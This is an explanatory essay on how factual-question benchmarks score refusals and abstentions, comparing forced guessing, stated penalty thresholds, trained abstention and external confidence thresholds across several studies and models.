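Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, and one grader counts 20 refusals while another counts 13. Accuracy is 40% with either grader, but accuracy on attempted questions is 50% with the first and 46% with the second. If each error loses a point, the net score is 0 with the first grader and −7 with the second. Accuracy is therefore least sensitive to how the grader recognises refusals, as long as the grader doesn't mistake correct hedged answers for refusals. The other two scores treat caution more fairly but depend more on the grader.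 Moon recommends that evaluators state how they code refusals and repeat important comparisons with a second method they have checked.

### Should an evaluator make the model guess?

If a factual benchmark is meant to compare how many facts two models can produce, a refusal is missing data, and there is a case for discouraging it. Claude Haiku 4.5 could score at most 18% because it declined so many questions, so its score would have been misleading as a measure of memory. Epoch AI has another reason to discourage refusals, because it feeds the results into an index that combines many benchmarks into one measure of capability. When refusals are below 1%, it also hardly matters how the grader defines them.

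Other ways of eliciting the hidden answers are more intrusive. Tao and colleagues, for instance, blocked the word "unsure" while the model was writing. An instruction doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, so it also works for commercial models.

But accuracy under forced guessing includes lucky guesses, which are far more common on some questions than on others. A model that knows only that a composer was Italian has a fair chance of being right if it guesses Rome or Florence as the birthplace, while a guess at an exact birthday almost always fails. The instruction to guess can also change answers that the model would have given anyway, which could be checked by comparing its accuracy under both prompts on the questions it answered both times. The instruction may also suppress refusals more in some models than in others, which publishing the remaining refusal rates would reveal.

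The stronger objection to forcing answers is that very few users tell a model that a wrong answer has no consequences, and for many of them it wouldn't be true. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini look nearly the same in the forced run, each wrong on more than three quarters of the questions. Given the question alone, GPT-5-mini was wrong on about a fifth. Someone choosing a model to answer questions without supervision needs to know that, and the forced run hides it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that accuracy can never reach 100% in practice, since some real questions have no answer that a model could find. SimpleQA avoids such questions, so telling a model to guess is reasonable there, but on a benchmark that includes them, the instruction would only make the model invent answers to them.

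Free replies show only how a model behaves with one particular prompt, and Moon's results suggest that a single line in the prompt can change the refusal rate by 50 points. The model may behave quite differently with another system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation).

Both sides have a good case because they measure different things. The hardest result to defend is a ranking of models by knowledge that uses plain accuracy but lets them decline to answer. That score shows how often a user gets a right answer, but it understates what cautious models know. As a measure of reliability, it also gives them no credit for the errors they avoid.

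An evaluator can run both versions and publish how many questions were answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined in each, as Kalai and colleagues did for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. The expense is modest, since their experiment with the four larger models cost $2,779 in total for five versions of the prompt and two replies to each of 4,326 questions.

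## Do models decline when the scoring rule says they should?

Kalai and colleagues test their open rubric, which states the scoring rule in the prompt, by adding two sentences to each question. One tells the model to abstain "if probability of being correct is < 75%". The other gives the model 75% of the credit for a correct answer if it abstains. If errors carry no penalty, the added text instead tells the model never to abstain.

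To follow such a rule, the model needs a usable estimate of its chance of being right and must compare that estimate with the threshold.

### Four commercial models under a stated rule

Kalai and colleagues also ran their four larger models on SimpleQA with stated thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties L of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The table gives points per 100 questions, and a model that declines every question scores 0. "Check" is the consistency check described earlier, which outputs "I don't know" when a model judges its two replies inconsistent.

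| Model | L = 1, not stated | L = 1, stated | L = 1, stated, with check | L = 3, stated | L = 9, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +43 | +46 | +55 | −5 | −150 |
| GPT-5 | +5 | +18 | +30 | −31 | −134 |
| Grok 4 | +2 | +22 | +26 | −17 | −119 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +7 | +14 | +17 | −20 | −101 |

Stating a penalty of 1 improved every model's score, and with one exception the models declined more often each time the stated threshold rose. They still didn't decline often enough. Without the check, all four would have scored higher at penalties of 3 and 9 by declining every question. Gemini 3 Pro's score of −150 means it got at least 17 of every 100 questions wrong, even though declining would have earned 90% of full credit.

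The models adjusted somewhat to the penalty. With the answers they gave when no rule was stated, GPT-5 would have scored about −350 and Grok 4 about −370 at a penalty of 9. Gemini 3 Pro adjusted least, and its score at that penalty rose only from about −180 to −150. It has the highest score at penalties of 1 and 3 but the lowest at 9, where Claude Opus 4.5 has the highest.

The experiment mainly tested whether a stated rule gives developers a reason to adopt the consistency check. Without a stated rule, the check had lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 10 points. With a stated penalty of 0, its accuracy rose from 71% to 73%, and the other three models gained one or two points.

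These two results come from different procedures. When the rule forbids abstaining, the model picks the better of its two replies and never outputs "I don't know", so the two extra points come from a second attempt. That supports the narrower conclusion that a developer can adapt a procedure to the scoring rule only if the prompt states the rule. For penalties above 0, the check stayed the same and raised all four models' scores.

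### Offering "I abstain" and raising the threshold

If a model declines more often after the evaluator states a rule, it may be following the threshold or just reacting to the mention of abstaining. Moon separated these explanations using the 12 small open models from the experiment on refusals. These are checkpoints (saved versions) of four models, each taken after training on example replies, after training on preferences between replies, and at release. Half of the 1,000 questions came from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which covers subjects from famous to obscure.

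On half of these questions, Moon combined the wording from Kalai and colleagues with the line that limits the reply to an answer or "I abstain". At a threshold of 0.75, that line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered the rate by 5.5 points, so the models answered more questions when the penalty for errors was larger.

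| Model | Rule only, t = 0.5 | Rule only, t = 0.9 | With "I abstain" line, t = 0.5 | With "I abstain" line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B (released version) | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B (released version) | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40% | 37% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

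The threshold didn't raise the rate with or without the line. With the line, this could be because the rate was already 93% and had little room to rise. But four other models started between 38% and 63%, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

The wording of the rule affected how often the model abstained more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, the model abstained 35% of the time with one paraphrase and 10% with another. When the prompt gave no threshold and only told it to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, it abstained 55% of the time. Kalai and colleagues had found in a small trial that stating a penalty worked about as well as stating the credit for abstaining, but their models were much larger.

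All 12 checkpoints scored between −23 and −108 points per 100 questions at a threshold of 0.75. The score alone can't show whether a model decides badly when to decline or knows too little, since these models got only 35% to 61% of the questions right when told to guess. One larger model, OLMo 2 32B, scored +33 under the same rule, although its abstention rate also hardly changed with the threshold.

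### Two tests of compliance

Moon also asked each question at five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99 and counted how often a model answered after declining at a lower one. A model that followed the rule and gave its best answer the same probability each time would never do this. If it declined the composer question at a threshold of 0.5, that probability would be below 0.5, so it would also decline at 0.9.

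Without the "I abstain" line, these reversals happened on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40.1% for the released version of OLMo 3. Random variation could cause some of them, and the stated threshold might change the model's confidence. Passing the test also proves little, because a model that declines every question passes.

With the line, OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5, and its guesses on those questions were right 32% of the time. This would be consistent with the rule if the model gave nearly every answer a probability below 0.5. Its confidence would then be too low on many questions, because better estimates would have identified a sizeable group of answers that were usually right.

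The other test, which Moon calls a probe, doesn't require the model to estimate anything. The prompt contains the model's own answer to a question, a stated probability that this answer is correct, the scoring rule, and an instruction to either give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. If it is 95%, the model should give the answer at both thresholds.

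Moon's measure is 1 for a model that switches from answering to abstaining exactly where the rule requires, and 0 for one that ignores the rule's threshold. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037 over 50 questions. A model that switches gradually around the right points would also score well below 1 (0.22 in one example), but most of the checkpoints' switching points were wrong too. When the rule's threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the stated probability at which the released version of OLMo 3 was equally likely to answer or abstain rose only from 0.55 to 0.68.

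The models did better when the prompt described a quiz question without showing one, averaging 0.18. Part of the difficulty may therefore be that a model judging a real answer relies on its own estimate of whether that answer is right. For Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, this estimate affected decisions about as much as the stated probability did. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 responded much more strongly to the probe, at 0.46 and 0.31, but the table shows that they hardly adjusted their abstentions on real questions.

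Moon also tested whether the models declined the right questions, using P(True) for comparison. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct. For every 100 abstentions, the models withheld about 7 more correct answers than they would have by declining the same number of questions with the lowest P(True). This result is fragile because it varied widely between checkpoints and depended on the grader.

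### Penalties, rewards and larger models

Several other studies vary the stated points, and the models in them respond unevenly. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, announced a reward for declining alongside the points for right and wrong answers. If a right answer earns a, a wrong one costs b and declining earns g, answering pays when

p > (b + g)/(a + b)

The table applies this formula to the paper's most extreme test, which used GPT-5 mini and PopQA. The last column gives the share of questions answered, calculated from the paper's error rates.

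| Right | Wrong | Declined | Answering pays above | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 69% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 69% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 75% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never | 43% |

A hundredfold penalty had no effect on how many questions GPT-5 mini answered. A hundredfold reward for declining had a large effect, but the model still answered 43% of the questions, even though an answer certain to be correct would have scored 39 points less than declining. Zong and colleagues conclude that the reward for declining matters far more than the penalty. The formula shows that the model wasn't maximising its score in any of the three extreme cases.

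Zong and colleagues use a prompt that states the points, asks for the model's confidence, and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. To evaluate the prompt, they first let the model answer or decline. If it declines, they then make it give its best guess, which shows whether declining avoided an error or withheld a correct answer.

With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions. It declined 64% of those it would have got wrong and answered 81% of those it would have got right. When the prompt didn't ask for its confidence, it answered only 25% and was worse at choosing which questions to decline. With a simpler prompt that just let it say "I don't know", Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2% of the questions.

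The paper reports that the full prompt improved the quality of abstentions by an average of 28.7% compared with a threshold on the model's stated confidence. Most of that improvement comes from Llama-3-8B. For GPT-5 mini, the threshold was slightly better than the full prompt.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models were similarly insensitive to penalties on Humanity's Last Exam. Abstention rates stayed nearly flat as the stated penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, although the confidence needed to justify answering rises from 9% to 99%. The models' stated confidence hardly changed either. Applying a threshold to that confidence afterwards avoided much of the loss, so the stated confidence contained useful information that the models' decisions to answer or abstain didn't reflect.

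GPT-4o responds to the threshold more clearly, but it declines too often. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), it declined more questions as the instructed threshold rose, but when its confidence was 80%, it declined half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Moon notes that it declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of only 10%. Larger models do respond to a threshold, then, but the four commercial models on SimpleQA declined too rarely when it was high.

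Models also adjust only partly to the scoring rule on multiple-choice tests. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) gives models questions with four options and tells them the points for right, wrong and refused answers. With 8 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model should never refuse, because answering is worthwhile above an 11% chance of being right and even a random guess has a 25% chance. With 1 and −8, it should answer only if its chance of being right is above 89%. Moon reports that leading models refused more as the penalty grew, but still didn't follow the best strategy. They chose better when the prompt broke the decision into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

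*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removes the correct option but still offers 4 points for a right answer, so that the scoring rule doesn't reveal the removal. Any option the model picks therefore loses between 0.5 and 2 points, depending on the stated penalty, while abstaining loses none. Moon reports that here, too, an instruction to abstain had a larger effect than the size of the penalty.

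### Questions without an answer

All the SimpleQA, TriviaQA and PopQA questions have answers, so a model should decline them only when it doesn't know enough. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers questions that nobody could answer as asked, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't stated. It has more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets, including questions with false premises or missing information and questions about matters of opinion. The prompts don't state a scoring rule.

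The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model declines to give a definite answer or points out what is missing. Across 20 models, the results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference on average.

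Training models to reason made them worse at declining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from, and the reasoning versions declined 24% less on average. A longer reasoning phase generally increased accuracy on answerable questions, but didn't improve results on unanswerable ones and often made them worse. The models often gave a definite final answer after reasoning text that expressed doubt or filled in the missing information.

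Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that reasoning training makes models decline less often because its reward favours definite answers. This matches the argument that accuracy-based scores encourage guessing. Reasoning models don't always decline less, though, since OpenAI found that o1-preview declined more SimpleQA questions than GPT-4o. A model might get better at detecting when it can't recall a fact, but worse at detecting when a question has no answer.

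The models are also from 2024 and early 2025, and the automatic grader agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. A system prompt describing when to abstain improved the results for both kinds of model.

### Training a model to follow a threshold

A developer can build the penalty into reinforcement learning. *Reinforced hesitation*, the method in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), gives a reply a reward of 1 if it is right, 0 if it is "I don't know" and −λ if it is wrong. Each value of λ produces a separate model, so the user can't change the threshold afterwards.

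*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried to train one model that would adjust to different thresholds, by stating a random threshold in each training prompt and setting the penalty to match. The trained model did not adjust to the stated threshold, and it declined to answer too often even when the threshold was 0.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to how the training algorithm normalizes rewards. The algorithm samples several replies to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose half of the replies are wrong and half decline. At a threshold of 0.5, the reward is −1 for a wrong reply and 0 for declining. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the training signal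 is −1 for a wrong reply and +1 for declining. At a threshold of 0.9, the rewards are −9 and 0, but the average and the standard deviation are also nine times as large, so the training signal is the same.

Only a group with right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserves information about the size of the penalty. Such groups were rare, so He and colleagues leave out the division. Large penalties would then dominate training, so the researchers multiply all rewards by a factor that gradually approaches 1 − p, where p is the threshold in the prompt. At the end of training, a right answer gets a reward of 1 − p, a wrong one −p and an abstention 0. Answering still has a higher expected reward than abstaining exactly when the chance of being right is above p.

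Averaged over eight benchmarks, the paper's 4-billion-parameter model declined about 19% of the questions when given a threshold of 0.1 and 49% when given 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from about 68% to 81%. The older training method produced nearly flat curves in the same test.

This is clear evidence that one model can learn to adjust, but its accuracy of 81% is below the stated target of 90%. At a penalty of 9, these averages give about −46 points per 100 questions. That is much better than the −178 the model would score if it behaved as it does at 0.1, but still worse than declining every question. Only three of the eight benchmarks test knowledge, and the rest test mathematics and science.

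Moon tried a simpler method on OLMo 3, showing it examples of when to answer and when to decline at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of new questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A second version, trained at four thresholds, did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose: 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made it answer 93% at 0.75, so whether it declined depended heavily on the prompt's wording.

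### Applying the threshold outside the model

The evaluator can also have the model answer every question and use a separate program to decide which answers to accept. In Moon's version, the program converts P(True) for each answer to a realistic probability, using other answers whose correctness is known, and accepts the answer if this probability is above the threshold. The table compares averages over the 12 checkpoints for this method and for the prompt that includes the "I abstain" line, with scores in points per 100 questions.

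| Threshold | Answered: prompt / program | Accuracy on these: prompt / program | Score: prompt / program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% / 46% | 82% / 71% | +5 / +18 |
| 0.75 | 9% / 17% | 84% / 82% | +3 / +5 |
| 0.9 | 8% / 4% | 81% / 89% | −5 / +1 |

The program can't accept more answers at a higher threshold, so it always passes the test for contradictory decisions. Its advantage is clear at 0.5, but the difference at 0.75 could be due to chance.

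The conversion from P(True) used graded answers to the same kind of questions, and it didn't transfer reliably to other kinds. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, the program accepted 29% of the answers and scored below 0, about 28 points per 100 questions worse than the prompt. Presumably an answer with the same P(True) is less likely to be right when the subject is more obscure. With the conversion fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the program was cautious and beat the prompt at a threshold of 0.5.

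Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with a more elaborate program in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They used 8,000 answers to TriviaQA questions to train a second copy of Qwen3-14B to judge the first copy's answers. On new TriviaQA questions, the trained judge accepted 30.9% of answers, compared with 20.2% for a program based on P(True), and the error rate among accepted answers was 14.5% rather than 23.0%. On NQ-Open, a different question set, the judge also scored higher than the P(True) program, but lower than a system that always declines.

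Terven and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with thresholds in the prompt and found no consistent gain. Each run used only 504 questions, so the result is weak evidence about longer training.

A fair comparison between training and external thresholds has to hold the number of answers constant. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident answers.

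One study compared TruthRL, which trains a model with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, with an external threshold used to decide when the original model should decline. When both methods answered the same share of questions, about 84% of the questions each one declined were ones the original model had got wrong. TruthRL was therefore not noticeably better than the threshold at choosing when to decline, but it had a lower error rate because training had made its answers more accurate.

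Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model only for accuracy and then applied an external threshold. Its error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's at the same coverage, though it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. The developer can also change the threshold at any time, whereas TruthRL's coverage barely changed even after retraining with different rewards. Moon cites a contrary result, in which models trained with reinforced hesitation, each for one penalty, did better than an external threshold when penalties were high. Better answers might explain that advantage too.

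### Users rarely state a penalty

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a penalty. A model could therefore learn to follow stated thresholds perfectly and still invent answers in ordinary conversations. A test without a stated rule is closer to normal use. With suitable penalties, it could also measure whether a model recognises, without being told, that a wrong lift capacity is worse than a wrong acronym.

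They reply that when the rules are unstated, a model always acts as if it were taking an exam. Students guess in exams that don't penalise errors and are more careful elsewhere, because they know which situation they are in. If benchmarks state their rules, a model can guess when the rules call for guessing without guessing everywhere else. A developer can also state a threshold once in the system prompt, so individual users don't have to.

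The reply successfully defends the incentive, but it doesn't show that models that behave well when the prompt states a scoring rule will also do so when it doesn't. The experiments with different wordings give reason to doubt this, since some models changed their behaviour completely after one added sentence about the length of the response.

### Stated penalties for ranked lists

All of these experiments concern single answers. None of them tests whether a model gives a shorter ranked list when it is told that each wrong name loses a certain number of points. The closest evidence is from the medical study, where a length penalty did shorten the lists, but that penalty was part of the training reward, not the prompt.

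An evaluator could adapt Moon's test for contradictory decisions. As the penalty for a wrong name rises, a model with fixed probabilities may drop cities from its list for the composer question, but it should never add one. If the list omits Graz at a penalty of 0.1 but includes it at 1, the model isn't applying the stated penalty to fixed probabilities.
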